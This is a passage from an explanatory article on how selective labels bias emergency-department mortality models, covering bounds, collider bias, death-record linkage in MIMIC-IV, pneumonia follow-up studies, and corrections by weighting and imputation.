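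The bounds allow for the possibility that all 730 patients who went home died, which nobody believes. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954 but later decided that its results were too wide to be useful. Manski argues that the bounds are the right place to start because any narrower range depends on an assumption, and researchers can then ask which assumptions are believable.

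If clinicians have some skill, so that the patients they send home are on average no more likely to die than the patients they admit with the same record, then mortality after discharge is at most 3.7%, and overall mortality lies between 0.99% and 3.7%. The two naive methods give the ends of this range. Counting the discharged patients as survivors gives 0.99%, and training only on the admitted patients gives 3.7%. The assumption about skill is fairly weak, but it can still fail, because some patients with a terminal illness go home because they would rather die there, and others leave against medical advice.

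*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the related problem of comparing an algorithm's decisions with a human's. If the human sees information that isn't in the record, the data can only narrow the result of the comparison to a range. To get a single result, the paper assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that strict overlap holds.

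### Patients whom clinicians never admit

Overlap is the condition that every kind of patient has some chance of admission:

P(D = admission | X) > 0 for every X.

Strict overlap requires the chance of admission to stay above some fixed level, such as 1%. The missing-at-random condition lets a researcher use admitted patients with a given record to stand in for discharged patients with the same record. Without overlap, some records have no admitted patients, so the condition does not help. The model still produces a prediction for discharged patients with those records by extrapolating from other patients, and that prediction depends on the shape of curve the developer chose.

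De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that overlap, the assumption that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled, is rarely reasonable under selective labels, even when there are no unobserved variables. The decision-maker is trying to predict the same outcome as the model, so when the answer is obvious, every expert makes the same decision. If that decision hides the outcome, such cases never get a label. For example, any emergency physician would send home a healthy 25-year-old with a sprained ankle, so a model trained on admitted patients has no outcomes for patients like this.

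Real admission rates show how thin the overlap gets. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, report them for 1.8 million emergency visits to the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, by triage level:

| Triage level | Share admitted |
|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | 64.8% |
| 2 | 38.6% |
| 3 | 16.0% |
| 4 | 1.9% |
| 5 (least urgent) | 0.5% |

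None of these rates is zero, so overlap holds if triage level is the only thing in X. But a low rate leaves few outcomes to learn from. In the data behind *Reducing Crowding in Emergency Departments With Early Prediction of Hospital Admission*, clinicians admitted 571 of 594 patients at level 1 and 23 of 2,155 at level 5. If each of those 23 had a 0.5% risk of death, the expected number of deaths among them would be about 0.1. X also contains much more than triage level, and the chance of admission is presumably even lower for level 5 patients who are young and have normal vital signs.

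Extrapolation doesn't always go wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a model to predict placement outside the home from calls to the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, using only the investigated calls because the others had no outcome. The model gave fairly low risks to calls that staff were almost certain to dismiss, so it at least agreed with the staff. The researchers then altered the data, keeping outcomes only for calls with more than a 90% chance of investigation and treating all other calls as correctly dismissed. A model trained on the remaining data did not generalize to the calls that staff confidently dismissed, and its poor performance showed only when the test included those calls.

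### A danger sign that looks weaker than it is

So far every patient has had the same record. When records differ, selection also distorts what the model learns about each variable.

Suppose the 1,000 patients above all have normal blood pressure, and add another 1,000 with low blood pressure, of whom 100 again look ill and 900 look well. Low blood pressure triples the risk in both groups, to 30% and 1.5%, which gives 43.5 expected deaths among the added patients (4.35%). Clinicians find low blood pressure alarming in itself, so they admit all 1,000 of them.

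Among admitted patients, mortality is 4.35% with low blood pressure and 3.7% with normal blood pressure, so a sign that triples the risk of death appears to raise it by less than a fifth. Most patients with normal blood pressure needed another reason to be admitted, often that they looked ill. A third of the admitted patients with normal blood pressure looked ill, compared with a tenth of those with low blood pressure. If low blood pressure had only doubled the risk, mortality among admitted patients who had it would have been 2.9%, and it would have looked protective. Asthma looked protective in the pneumonia data, probably because asthmatic patients got better treatment. In this example, the same pattern can appear even though treatment has no effect.

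The size of the distortion follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For patients with record X,

odds of death among the admitted = true odds of death × k(X),

k(X) = P(D = admission | X, Y = 1) / P(D = admission | X, Y = 0).

k is how many times more likely clinicians are to admit a patient who will die than one with the same record who will live. Among patients with normal blood pressure, they admit 68% of those who will die and 26% of those who will live, so k is about 2.6. They admit everyone with low blood pressure, so k is 1 for that group. The true odds ratio for death, comparing low with normal blood pressure, is 3.1, but among admitted patients it shrinks to 3.1 / 2.6 = 1.2.

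Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, state this result for regression coefficients. They write the chance of selection as

log P(S = 1 | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY,

where S = 1 means that a person is in the data. In logistic regression, the coefficient of X among the selected people equals the true coefficient plus δ₃. The other terms have no effect on it. Selection can depend heavily on both X and Y without distorting the coefficient, provided that the two do not interact on this scale.

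A long-running study of families around Bristol, England, illustrates the result. A mother's education should have no bearing on whether her child is a boy or a girl, and across all the families the coefficient linking them was −0.018, which is compatible with zero. Many families later dropped out, and 36% of the daughters but only 22% of the sons answered a questionnaire at age 20. Among those who answered, the coefficient was 0.116, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Selection had moved it by 0.134, close to the δ₃ estimate of 0.133. Five other traits of the mothers were also related to who answered, but only smoking showed a clear distortion of the same kind.

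*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) describes a similar distortion in medical data on 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. Among those who had a mammogram, breast cancer risk appeared to rise with age and then fall, although earlier research shows that it keeps rising. Routine screening in the UK starts at 50. Women who have a mammogram well before then often have a particular reason, so young tested women are at much higher risk than young untested women.

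A Danish study is closer to hospital mortality, but its results are harder to interpret. Zhang, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of potential collider bias in estimating the association between long-term exposure*, followed 3.7 million residents through the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. A small increase in fine-particle air pollution was associated with a 23% higher rate of death from COVID-19 in the whole population, but only a 4% higher rate among patients in hospital with the disease. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to selection. However, only the population figure includes any effect of pollution on catching the virus, so some gap would appear even without selection bias.

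### When the ranking survives

If k is the same for every patient, selection multiplies each patient's odds of death by k. In a logistic regression, this changes only the intercept, the term that sets the overall level of risk. With k at 2.6, a true risk of 1% becomes 2.6% and a true risk of 10% becomes 22%. These predictions are badly calibrated, but they still rank patients correctly, so a department that uses the model only to decide whom to see first would be unaffected.

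k is constant when selection depends on the outcome alone, and it's hard to see how emergency admission could work that way. Clinicians can't admit more than 100% of the patients who will die, so k could be 2.6 everywhere only if they never admitted more than 39% of the future survivors with any given record. In practice they admit nearly everyone whose record looks bad enough, so k must be close to 1 for those patients. It can be large only where the record looks reassuring. Selection will therefore tend to raise low predicted risks more than high ones, bringing the predictions closer together.

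The model ranks two groups of patients correctly as long as the true odds rise by a larger factor between them than k falls. In the example, this holds if low blood pressure triples the risk (3.1 against 2.6) but not if it only doubles it (2.0 against 2.6). Strong predictors should therefore keep their direction more often than weak ones. In emergency visits simulated by Sadhuka and colleagues, a logistic regression trained only on recorded outcomes still ranked the unlabelled patients fairly well (AUROC 0.722), but its expected calibration error was 0.302.

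### Electrocardiograms that looked safe

A model can also tend to rank lower-risk patients above higher-risk ones. The three electrocardiogram (ECG) models of Schubert and colleagues did this for untested patients, ranking them less accurately than random guessing would. Their paper proposes an explanation.

One example is acute coronary syndrome, a sudden drop in the blood supply to the heart. Some forms show clearly on an ECG, but others, such as unstable angina, can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors who order catheterization for a patient with a normal ECG usually have another reason, such as worrying symptoms or a blood test result. The tested patients with normal ECGs therefore include many with disease that the ECG cannot show, and a model trained on tested patients learns to associate a normal ECG with higher risk. In the notation above, k is large for normal ECGs and close to 1 for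 abnormal ones.

Schubert and colleagues built a simulation in which 70% of cases are invisible on the ECG and equally common whatever it shows. Patients with invisible disease have a warning sign 90% of the time, and others have it 10% of the time. Doctors test 90% of patients with the warning sign. They test only 5% of the others if the ECG looks entirely normal, rising to 90% if it looks as bad as possible. These settings imply the following risks of disease:

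| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

A model that perfectly estimates risk among tested patients can rank untested patients backwards. Its AUROC among the untested patients was 0.38. The reversal disappeared when either testing was closer to random or fewer than about 35% of cases were invisible. Reweighting the tested patients by what the ECG showed made no difference, because the problem came from information outside the ECG.

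The researchers used ECGs from real patients at a hospital in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. They trained separate models to recognize different forms of the disease. They then applied these models to 65,854 emergency visits at an American hospital in which doctors had ordered neither catheterization nor a stress test, and checked for major cardiac events within 30 days.

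| Label used in training | AUROC for that label in Chongqing | AUROC for events in untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern (ST elevation) | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.310 |

Among untested visits, 34.3% of the tenth that the unstable angina model scored lowest had an event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome gave a U-shaped curve, with events most common at both ends of its scale. About 70% of the positive cases in that model's training data were unstable angina.

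The unstable angina result may have a simpler explanation. The comparison group in training appears to have included heart attacks, so the model could have learned that an ECG typical of a heart attack counts against unstable angina. It would then rank the patients in most danger lowest, with or without selective testing. This would also explain why, even among catheterized patients, those who had cardiac events tended to get lower scores (AUROC 0.402). The objection does not apply to the model that predicts any acute coronary syndrome or to the three models trained on stents and bypass surgery, and selective testing is a good candidate explanation for their results.

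The same mechanism should apply to admission. Some patients die of conditions that hardly show in their triage data, such as a stroke whose only early sign is slurred speech. If clinicians notice the speech and admit the patient, a model will learn to associate normal vital signs with those deaths. A complete reversal seems less likely than it was for the ECGs, because vital signs and age predict death fairly well and admission is much less selective overall. Doctors catheterized patients in only 2,437 of the American visits, while Boston clinicians admitted patients in nearly half of theirs. But at the lowest triage levels, admission is as rare as catheterization was, so the model is most likely to overstate risk for the patients sent home from those levels.

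Admission also differs from catheterization because it comes with treatment. A catheter examination shows whether an artery is already narrowed, whereas hospital treatment can prevent the death that the model is trying to predict. Effective treatment can therefore make the model underestimate the risk for patients with dangerous records. Because selection also makes it overestimate the risk for patients with reassuring records, the model understates the difference in risk between the two groups.

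Schubert and colleagues recommend either training on labels that the inputs can reveal or adding the missing inputs. Narrowing the label makes little sense for a triage model, since a department wants to prevent deaths whether or not the vital signs gave a warning. Adding inputs is more promising. Every arriving patient's record could include the four-category rating that the Hillerød phlebotomist made at a glance, and X would then include some of what is now unobservable.

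## Finding the missing deaths in registries and follow-up

The most direct remedy is to change the label from death in hospital to death within a fixed period of the emergency visit, such as 7 or 30 days, and check death records for every patient. The new label means the same thing for a patient who spent three weeks on a ward and for one who went home after an hour. With complete death records, a model could estimate the risk under usual care, P(Y = 1 | X), without assuming anything about why clinicians admitted some patients and not others.

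The follow-up period should start at the visit, because that is when the model makes its prediction. Its length is a compromise. Few patients die within a week, so a period that short leaves little to learn from, but many deaths within a year have nothing to do with the visit.

### Matching patients to death records

Death certificates don't carry hospital patient numbers, so linking them to hospital records means matching names, dates of birth and social security numbers. The curators of MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, did this with the Massachusetts registry of vital records. They first listed every pair of records that agreed exactly on full name, on social security number, or on last name and date of birth, which gave 717,092 possible pairs for 150,832 people. They then scored how closely the other details agreed, allowing for misspelled names and mistyped digits, and applied a series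 of rules until only unlikely pairs remained. They accepted a match for 65,805 people. About 78% of the matches agreed exactly on last name, date of birth and social security number.

Linkage can miss a true match, for example because a woman changed her name when she married, or it can match a living patient to a stranger's death. Missed matches are hard to notice because a death registry lists only the dead. Researchers treat everyone without a match as a survivor, so a missed death is labeled as survival rather than as missing data.

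For deaths soon after a visit, missed matches usually cause more error than false ones. Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 patients home and 120 die within a week. If the linkage misses one death in ten, the data lose 12 deaths. If it also matches 500 survivors to strangers whose deaths are scattered over ten years, only about one of those 500 dates will fall in the week after the patient's visit. It therefore makes sense to accept matches fairly generously, as the MIMIC curators did. Some false matches will also be discovered when a supposedly dead patient returns to the hospital.

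Even imperfect linkage removes most of the error that selective labels cause. For the 1,000 invented patients with identical records and a true risk of 1.45%, training only on the admitted patients gave a risk estimate of 3.7%, and counting everyone who went home as a survivor gave 0.99%. Linkage that finds 90% of the deaths at home gives an estimate of 1.40%, and linkage that finds 71% gives 1.32%.

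### The linked deaths in MIMIC-IV

Johnson and colleagues added the state records in version 2.0 of the database, in June 2022. Among patients who had been in intensive care, the number of recorded deaths rose from 8,223 to 23,844. Earlier versions had therefore lacked nearly two thirds of these deaths, although many of the missing deaths happened months after the patient left. The curators collected the death records two years after the last discharge in the database, so delays in registration should have little effect.

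To protect privacy, the curators delete any date of death more than a year after the patient's last hospital discharge. The wording of this rule is unclear for the 141,175 patients who only visited the emergency department and so have no hospital discharge. According to the July 2024 release notes for version 3.0, deaths outside the hospital are available for up to a year after discharge from either the hospital or the emergency department.

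A researcher can therefore take a patient who went home, count the days from the visit to death, and label the patient as dead or alive at 7 or 30 days. The database's curators shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so the intervals are real. This method could label many of the 222,071 visits that Sadhuka and colleagues' multi-stage model treats as censored.

A blank date of death can still mean either that the patient survived the year or that the patient died and the linkage found no record. The curators searched only the Massachusetts registry, so a patient who goes home to New Hampshire and dies there will usually look like a survivor. Outside researchers can't correct this, because the public data contain no names or Social Security numbers to search with.

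The hospital records deaths on its own wards directly, but a death at home gets into the data only if the linkage succeeds. The deaths still missing are therefore mostly those outside the hospital, so some selective labelling remains, though it is much milder.

### How many deaths hospitals miss

Many US hospitals don't have even this much. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compared the death records of two Texas health systems with the Social Security Administration's Death Master File, a national list of deaths. The study covered 904,581 people who had been patients of both systems between 2007 and 2020. At least one of the three sources listed 19,691 of them as dead.

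| Source | Deaths listed | Share of the 19,691 |
|---|---|---|
| Health system A | 14,659 | 74% |
| Health system B | 3,951 | 20% |
| Death Master File | 5,295 | 27% |

Only 209 deaths, about 1%, appeared in all three sources, and 80% appeared in just one. Part of the explanation is a policy change. In November 2011 the Social Security Administration removed the records it had received from the states from the public version of its file, which eliminated about 4.2 million existing entries and left many later deaths out. (The MIMIC curators avoided the file because of concerns about its quality.)

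A hospital system may also miss deaths when patients move to another system. System A recorded 11,768 deaths that system B did not, and 41% of those patients had stopped visiting B while continuing to visit A. Hospitals seem more likely to learn of a death if the person was still their patient. This is a problem for a triage model, because someone who visits an emergency department once and goes home may have no further contact with the hospital.

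The sources also contain false deaths. Wang and colleagues found that 8.5% of the people listed in the Death Master File had a hospital visit more than a year after their recorded death, compared with 1.2% for system A and 0.4% for system B. The total of 19,691 therefore includes some living people, and it omits anyone whose death none of the three sources recorded. The shares in the table only roughly measure how complete each source is.

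The National Death Index, which researchers can search for a fee, is more complete than the Death Master File. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the index captured 87% to 97% of deaths, compared with 71% to 83% for the Death Master File. They put its price at 15 cents per patient per year, so a hospital could search one year of deaths for all 141,175 of MIMIC's emergency-only patients for about $21,000.

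Online death notices are another possible source. *Augmenting fact and date of death in electronic health records* (2026) describes a search of 8.1 million internet records for the names and dates of birth of 78,848 dead patients of Mass General Brigham, in Boston, and Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in Tennessee. The search found 30,067 matches, and more than 98% were correct at both institutions. Adding them to the hospitals' own records increased the capture of deaths by 24% in Boston and 18% in Tennessee. However, more than half of the patients had no match, and whether a family publishes an obituary presumably depends on its income and customs.

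### Outcomes that are easier to see in some groups

Yan (2025), in *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, calls the probability that an outcome appears in the data, given that it happened, its observability. If there are no false positives,

recorded risk = true risk × observability.

Yan calls observability differential when it differs between groups. Suppose two groups both have a 1% risk of death, and the data capture 95% of the deaths in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded risks are 0.95% and 0.60%, and a model that can tell the groups apart will predict a lower risk for the second.

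Yan's main example is readmission within 30 days among patients with kidney failure at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. Duke's records miss a readmission if the patient goes to another hospital. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, also covers most patients with kidney failure, and its claims should show readmissions to any hospital. Yan could not match individual patients, so the method compares rates instead, giving more weight to the Medicare patients who most resemble Duke's in age, sex, race, length of stay and diagnoses. The readmission rate was 27.4% in the weighted Medicare data and 25.1% in Duke's records, so observability was 25.1 / 27.4, or about 92%.

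The estimate was lower for some groups. It was 98% for men and 84% for women. For Hispanic patients it was 57%, but Duke had only 93 hospital stays by Hispanic patients, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 31% to 84%. A hospital could use the same method to estimate what share of deaths its records miss, but the method would not identify which patients had died. The estimate would also be wrong if the hospital's patients differed from the Medicare patients in a relevant way that the shared variables did not capture.

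Yan also asks whether a model should include a variable that affects whether the outcome is recorded. In simulations where the variable affected only the recording, including it made the model understate risk for the group with worse records, while leaving it out spread the error evenly across both groups. When the variable affected the true risk but not the recording, it was better to include it.

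A developer can't tell from recorded outcomes whether a variable affects the outcome itself or only whether it gets recorded, because including the variable improves the fit in both cases. In a test at one of Duke's hospitals, adding whether the patient lived in the same county narrowed the calibration gap between local and other patients from 1.8 to 1.0 percentage points. Yan still argues for leaving it out, assuming that living nearby affects where patients are readmitted but not whether they are. The patient's home state could cause the same problem with linked Massachusetts deaths, because out-of-state patients who died after going home could appear to have survived.

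### Early deaths after emergency discharge

In *Early death after discharge from emergency departments* (2017), Obermeyer, Cohn and colleagues measured, on a national scale, deaths that hospital data leave out. They took a 20% sample of patients in traditional Medicare who visited an emergency department between 2007 and 2012, and counted deaths within seven days of discharge. To focus on deaths that clinicians had probably not expected, they excluded patients aged 90 or over, those in nursing homes or hospice care, and those with a diagnosis that implied a poor outlook, such as cancer in the previous year or a heart attack found during the visit. These exclusions removed 43% of the 28 million visits.

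Of the 10,093,678 remaining visits in the Medicare study that ended with the patient going home, 12,375 (0.12%) were followed by death within a week. That is about 10,000 deaths a year nationally. The average age at death was 69. At academic hospitals the rate was about 0.06%. These two rates would give roughly 270 and 130 deaths within a week if applied to the 222,071 Boston visits without an in-hospital outcome. The true figure could be outside that range because Boston's patients include many younger adults, as well as very ill people whom the Medicare study excluded.

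The measured death rate depends heavily on the follow-up window and the choice of patients. In *Ambulatory Follow-up and Outcomes Among Medicare Beneficiaries After Emergency Department Discharge*, 1.4% of patients aged 65 and over died within 30 days of being sent home, almost twelve times the seven-day rate above. Some of those patients were presumably dying already and preferred to be at home. A model trained on 30-day deaths would learn to flag them as well, which would be of little use to the clinician.

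Obermeyer and colleagues also compared hospitals by how readily they admitted patients. The last row of the table follows from the other three.

| | Fifth of hospitals that admitted least | Fifth of hospitals that admitted most |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent home | 85% | 44% |
| Deaths within 7 days among those sent home | 0.27% | 0.08% |
| Deaths within 7 days among all patients | 0.3% | 1.0% |
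| Share of all these deaths that followed discharge home | about three quarters | 3% to 4% |

A label based on in-hospital death misses few of the early deaths in this population at hospitals that admit most patients, but misses most of them at hospitals that admit few. The exclusions exaggerate this difference somewhat, because they removed heart attacks and other emergencies that nearly always lead to admission. Still, a developer with only inpatient data from a hospital with a low admission rate has good reason to worry about missed deaths.

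Some diagnoses were also more common before these deaths. Compared with all other visits, visits that preceded an early death were 4.4 times as likely to have a diagnosis of altered mental status, 3.1 times as likely to have one of breathlessness and 3.0 times as likely to have one of fatigue or general malaise. The ratio for chest pain was 0.8. Obermeyer and colleagues speculate that pain gets more of a doctor's attention than vague symptoms, or that chest pain benefits from cheap tests and established procedures. Linking death records to visits would let a model learn from these cases.

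The hospitals with low admission rates had healthier patients overall, yet more of those they sent home died. This does not show that the hospitals should have admitted more people, because many of them were rural and their patients may have had more trouble getting follow-up care. Obermeyer and colleagues say their study could not determine whether admission would have prevented the deaths. A death record shows only what happened after the patient went home, so the outcome under admission remains unknown.

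### Pneumonia patients followed at home

Researchers can also enroll patients at the visit and contact them later. Pneumonia researchers did this in the 1990s, which partly tested the assumption that patients who do well in hospital would do equally well at home.

The Pneumonia Severity Index uses 20 facts about a patient to sort them into one of five classes by risk of death within 30 days. Michael Fine and colleagues introduced it in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997). They derived the index from 14,199 inpatients, the same number as in the Pittsburgh group's database. They then checked it on another 38,039 inpatients and on 2,287 patients from the PORT study, which included people treated at home.

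In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues trained and tested new models on the same 2,287 patients. Research assistants at five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, had looked for eligible patients every day and followed those who enrolled for 30 days, wherever they were treated. This follow-up avoids selection by admission, but only 57% of the 4,002 eligible patients enrolled, which introduces selection by consent. The models used information that is often available just before the admission decision, an improvement on the 1997 database, which used values from the first 48 hours in hospital.

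The models predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure. The best of the 11 models, a neural network, had an AUROC of 0.863 on 686 test patients. At the cut-off the researchers examined, it recommended home treatment for 394 patients, of whom 5 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Clinicians had sent 280 patients home, and 5 of them (1.8%) had one. The model therefore seemed to allow more patients to be treated at home at no greater risk.

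The published counts are enough to split the test patients by both the model's recommendation and the clinician's decision:

| | Clinician sent home | Clinician admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommended home | 262, of whom 2 had a dire outcome (0.8%) | 132, of whom 3 had one (2.3%) |
| Model recommended hospital | 18, of whom 3 had one (17%) | 274, of whom 71 had one (26%) |

All the data in the left-hand column came from follow-up, including the data on the 18 patients whom clinicians sent home when the model would have advised against it. Three of the 18 had poor outcomes. That is a small number, but it is some evidence that the model can identify patients whose risk clinicians underestimate. Inpatient data would have included none of the 18.

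The case for sending more patients home depends on the 132 patients whom clinicians admitted but the model considered safe to send home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how these patients would have fared at home, and assume that their outcomes would have been the same. Even with hospital care, 3 of the 132 had dire outcomes, compared with 2 of the 262 whom both the model and the clinicians considered safe. The difference could easily be chance, but it would also be expected if clinicians had noticed something that the 158 clinical variables did not capture. If home treatment had led to three more dire outcomes among the 132, the model's error rate would have been 8 in 394, or 2.0%, and its advantage over the clinicians would have disappeared.

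## Corrections by weighting and imputation

A hospital that cannot trace deaths at home can still try to correct its training data statistically. Weighting makes some admitted patients count for more than others, so that together they resemble everyone who arrived. Imputation fills in an estimated outcome for each patient who went home. The true outcomes of those patients remain unknown under both methods, so the accuracy of the results depends on the assumptions behind them.

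### Inverse-probability weighting

If clinicians admit one in five patients of a certain kind, each admitted patient of that kind can stand in for five arrivals: herself and four who went home. Researchers therefore give every admitted patient the weight

w = 1 / π(X), where π(X) = P(D = admission | X).

To see why this works, take all the patients with record X. Clinicians admit a share π(X) of them, a share P(Y = 1 | X, D = admission) of the admitted patients die, and each death counts 1/π(X) times. The number of weighted deaths per arriving patient is then

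π(X) × P(Y = 1 | X, D = admission) × 1/π(X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = admission).

If outcomes are missing at random, this equals the true risk, P(Y = 1 | X). Researchers don't know the admission probability π(X) exactly, but they can estimate it by training a second model to predict admission. Its labels are not selective, because the data include the admission decision for every visit.

Suppose triage staff had recorded which of the 1,000 invented patients with otherwise identical records looked ill. We expect 14.5 of the 1,000 patients to die. Clinicians admitted 90% of the patients who looked ill and 20% of the others.

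| | Admitted | Deaths | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 90 | 9 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 100 | 10 |
| Look well | 180 | 0.9 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 900 | 4.5 |
| Total | 270 | 9.9 | | 1,000 | 14.5 |

Weighting gives the correct mortality, 1.45%, when the patients' appearance is recorded. If it isn't, all 1,000 patients have the same X and the same 27% chance of admission, so every weight is 1/0.27, or 3.7. Weighting then scales the 270 admitted patients up to 1,000 and their 9.9 deaths up to 36.7, so the estimate stays at 3.7%.

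Admitted patients with the same record all get the same weight, so weighting can't change the death rate among them. It only changes how much each record counts when the model is fitted. This helps a model that is too simple to fit every kind of patient well, but a flexible model with plenty of data would make much the same predictions with or without the weights. Weighting has more effect when the training data include a variable that the final model won't have, such as a rating of the patient's appearance that staff collected only during a study.

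In Schubert and colleagues' electrocardiogram simulation, weights based on the electrocardiogram alone made no difference. Weights based on the true chance of testing, which accounted for the warning sign that the model could not see, made the ranking of untested patients better than chance again. Researchers with real data don't have those weights. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* lists interviews, free text, documents and unlogged history as "soft information" that can make weighting fail. Emergency clinicians use most of these.

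*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines weights with a model of the outcome to correct for selective labels. This method is doubly robust, like the child-welfare evaluation described earlier, so it tolerates an error in either the weights or the outcome model, but not both. It still assumes that decisions depend only on recorded data.

Schoeffer and colleagues tried weighting on data from cardiac arrest patients. The label was recovery, and the decision to withdraw life support hid whether a patient would have recovered. This setting is closer to admission and mortality than the simulated electrocardiograms are, but it has the same weakness, because the researchers concluded that the labels were not missing at random.

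### When the weights explode

Weights become very large when clinicians rarely admit a certain kind of patient. With the Mount Sinai hospitals' admission rates, weights based on triage level alone would be about 1.5 for level 1 and 200 for level 5.

In the smaller dataset mentioned earlier, clinicians admitted 23 of 2,155 patients at level 5, so weighting would count each admitted patient as about 94 people. If the true risk of death were 0.5%, about 11 of the 2,155 would die. There is an 89% chance that none of the 23 admitted patients would die, which would make the weighted estimate zero. If at least one died, the estimate would be at least 94 deaths. The estimate would be correct on average over many such datasets but far too low or too high in each one.

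Analysts can cap the weights to stabilize the estimates. With a cap of 20, those 23 patients would count as 460 people instead of 2,155, and the estimate would again depend too much on the kinds of patients clinicians usually admit.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, make the same objection to weighting for diagnostic tests. If every patient's chance of getting a test is between η and 1 − η, the variance of the estimate can grow in proportion to 1/(η(1 − η)), which is about 11 when η is 10% and about 101 when η is 1%. They expect small values of η in medicine because clinicians often follow thresholds, testing patients who have the symptoms that warrant a test and not testing those who don't. If clinicians never admit a certain kind of patient, the data contain no admitted patients of that kind to weight.

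### Counting discharged patients as survivors

The crudest form of imputation labels everyone who went home as alive. For patients with record X, the recorded risk is then

true risk × P(D = admission | X, Y = 1),

where the second factor is the share of future deaths that clinicians catch by admitting the patient. In the 1,000-patient example they catch 68%, so the recorded risk is 0.99% instead of 1.45%.

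Counting discharged patients as survivors is crude, but it can still rank patients correctly by risk. In the earlier blood pressure example, training on admitted patients alone nearly hid the difference between normal and low pressure. Counting discharged patients as survivors gives risks of 0.99% for normal pressure and 4.35% for low pressure. The true risks are 1.45% and 4.35%, so the method exaggerates the difference but preserves the order. It does so whenever clinicians admit a larger share of the patients who will die in groups whose records look worse.

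Sadhuka and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated emergency visits. Labeling patients with hidden outcomes as survivors gave a slightly higher AUROC than training on observed outcomes alone (0.739 versus 0.722) and a lower calibration error (0.166 versus 0.302). However, it estimated the true effect of each variable less accurately, with an average error of 0.51 per coefficient versus 0.21.

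The researchers also tested the method on the real Boston records, so it is one of the few in this section tested on admission and mortality. It did worse there. Among women, its calibration error was 0.472, compared with 0.145 for the model trained on observed outcomes. But the researchers could score mortality predictions only for hospitalized patients, and they averaged those scores with scores for predicting admission to intensive care.

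The average error of 47 percentage points is also oddly large. Only about 1% of the imputed labels are deaths, and an ordinary logistic regression reproduces the average of its training labels. Since deaths and intensive care admissions are both uncommon, its average error should be well under ten percentage points. Perhaps the fitting procedure gave extra weight to the rare deaths. Either way, the result is weak evidence about how the method would perform on patients who went home.

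### Groups with different amounts of missing data

Clinicians may catch a larger share of deaths in some groups of patients than in others. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied this problem for diagnostic tests, where developers often label untested patients as healthy. They define disparate censorship as a difference in testing rates between groups, and undertesting as a difference that remains among patients at equal risk. The distinction matters because a group's lower testing rate might simply reflect lower risk.

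The same thing can happen with admission. Suppose two groups each have a 2% risk of death, and clinicians admit 80% of those who will die in one group but only 50% in the other. If developers count everyone who went home as a survivor, the recorded risks are 1.6% and 1.0%. A model that can tell the groups apart will predict a lower risk for the second, and clinicians who trust the model will admit even fewer people from that group. In the Boston data, according to Sadhuka and colleagues, clinicians admitted 46% of women and 52% of men, so mortality labels are missing more often for women. Those rates alone don't show whether women were less likely to be admitted than men at equal risk.

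Chang and colleagues worked out when undertesting makes a model rank patients in one group less accurately than those in another. They simulated two groups of equal size in which ten recorded features fully determined who was ill.

- If the groups had the same features and the same risks, undertesting caused no gap, because the model could not tell them apart.
- If one group was at higher risk and clinicians undertested it, the gap in AUROC grew as they missed more cases.
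- If clinicians undertested the lower-risk group instead, the gap was at most 0.01, since that group had few cases to miss.
- If the signs of illness differed between the groups, the gap widened as the signs diverged and testing became less frequent in one group.

These results assume that the record contains every direct cause of the illness, so they leave out unobservables such as slurred speech.

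Chang and colleagues also compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV between 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Clinicians were significantly less likely to order several common tests for Black patients, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The comparison did not adjust for risk, so it does not prove undertesting. It also covers tests during a hospital stay, not the decision to admit.

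### Filling in a model's predictions

Developers can impute the missing outcomes instead of counting every discharged patient as a survivor. They train a model on admitted patients, use it to predict outcomes for discharged patients, and then train a final model on everyone. If both models use the same data, this adds very little. In the 1,000-patient example, the first model would assign a 3.7% risk to each of the 730 patients who went home. That adds 26.8 imputed deaths to the 9.9 among admitted patients, so the final model also learns a risk of 3.7%. Imputation could help if the first model also used later information, such as whether the patient returned to the hospital the next day.

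Chang and Wiens developed a more careful version for disparate censorship. They adapted expectation-maximization, a standard statistical technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses. In their setting, T is 1 if clinicians tested the patient and 0 otherwise. The observed label, ỹ, is the test result for tested patients and 0 for everyone else. The method has five steps:

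1. Train an outcome model on tested patients only. Its prediction for a patient is ŷ.
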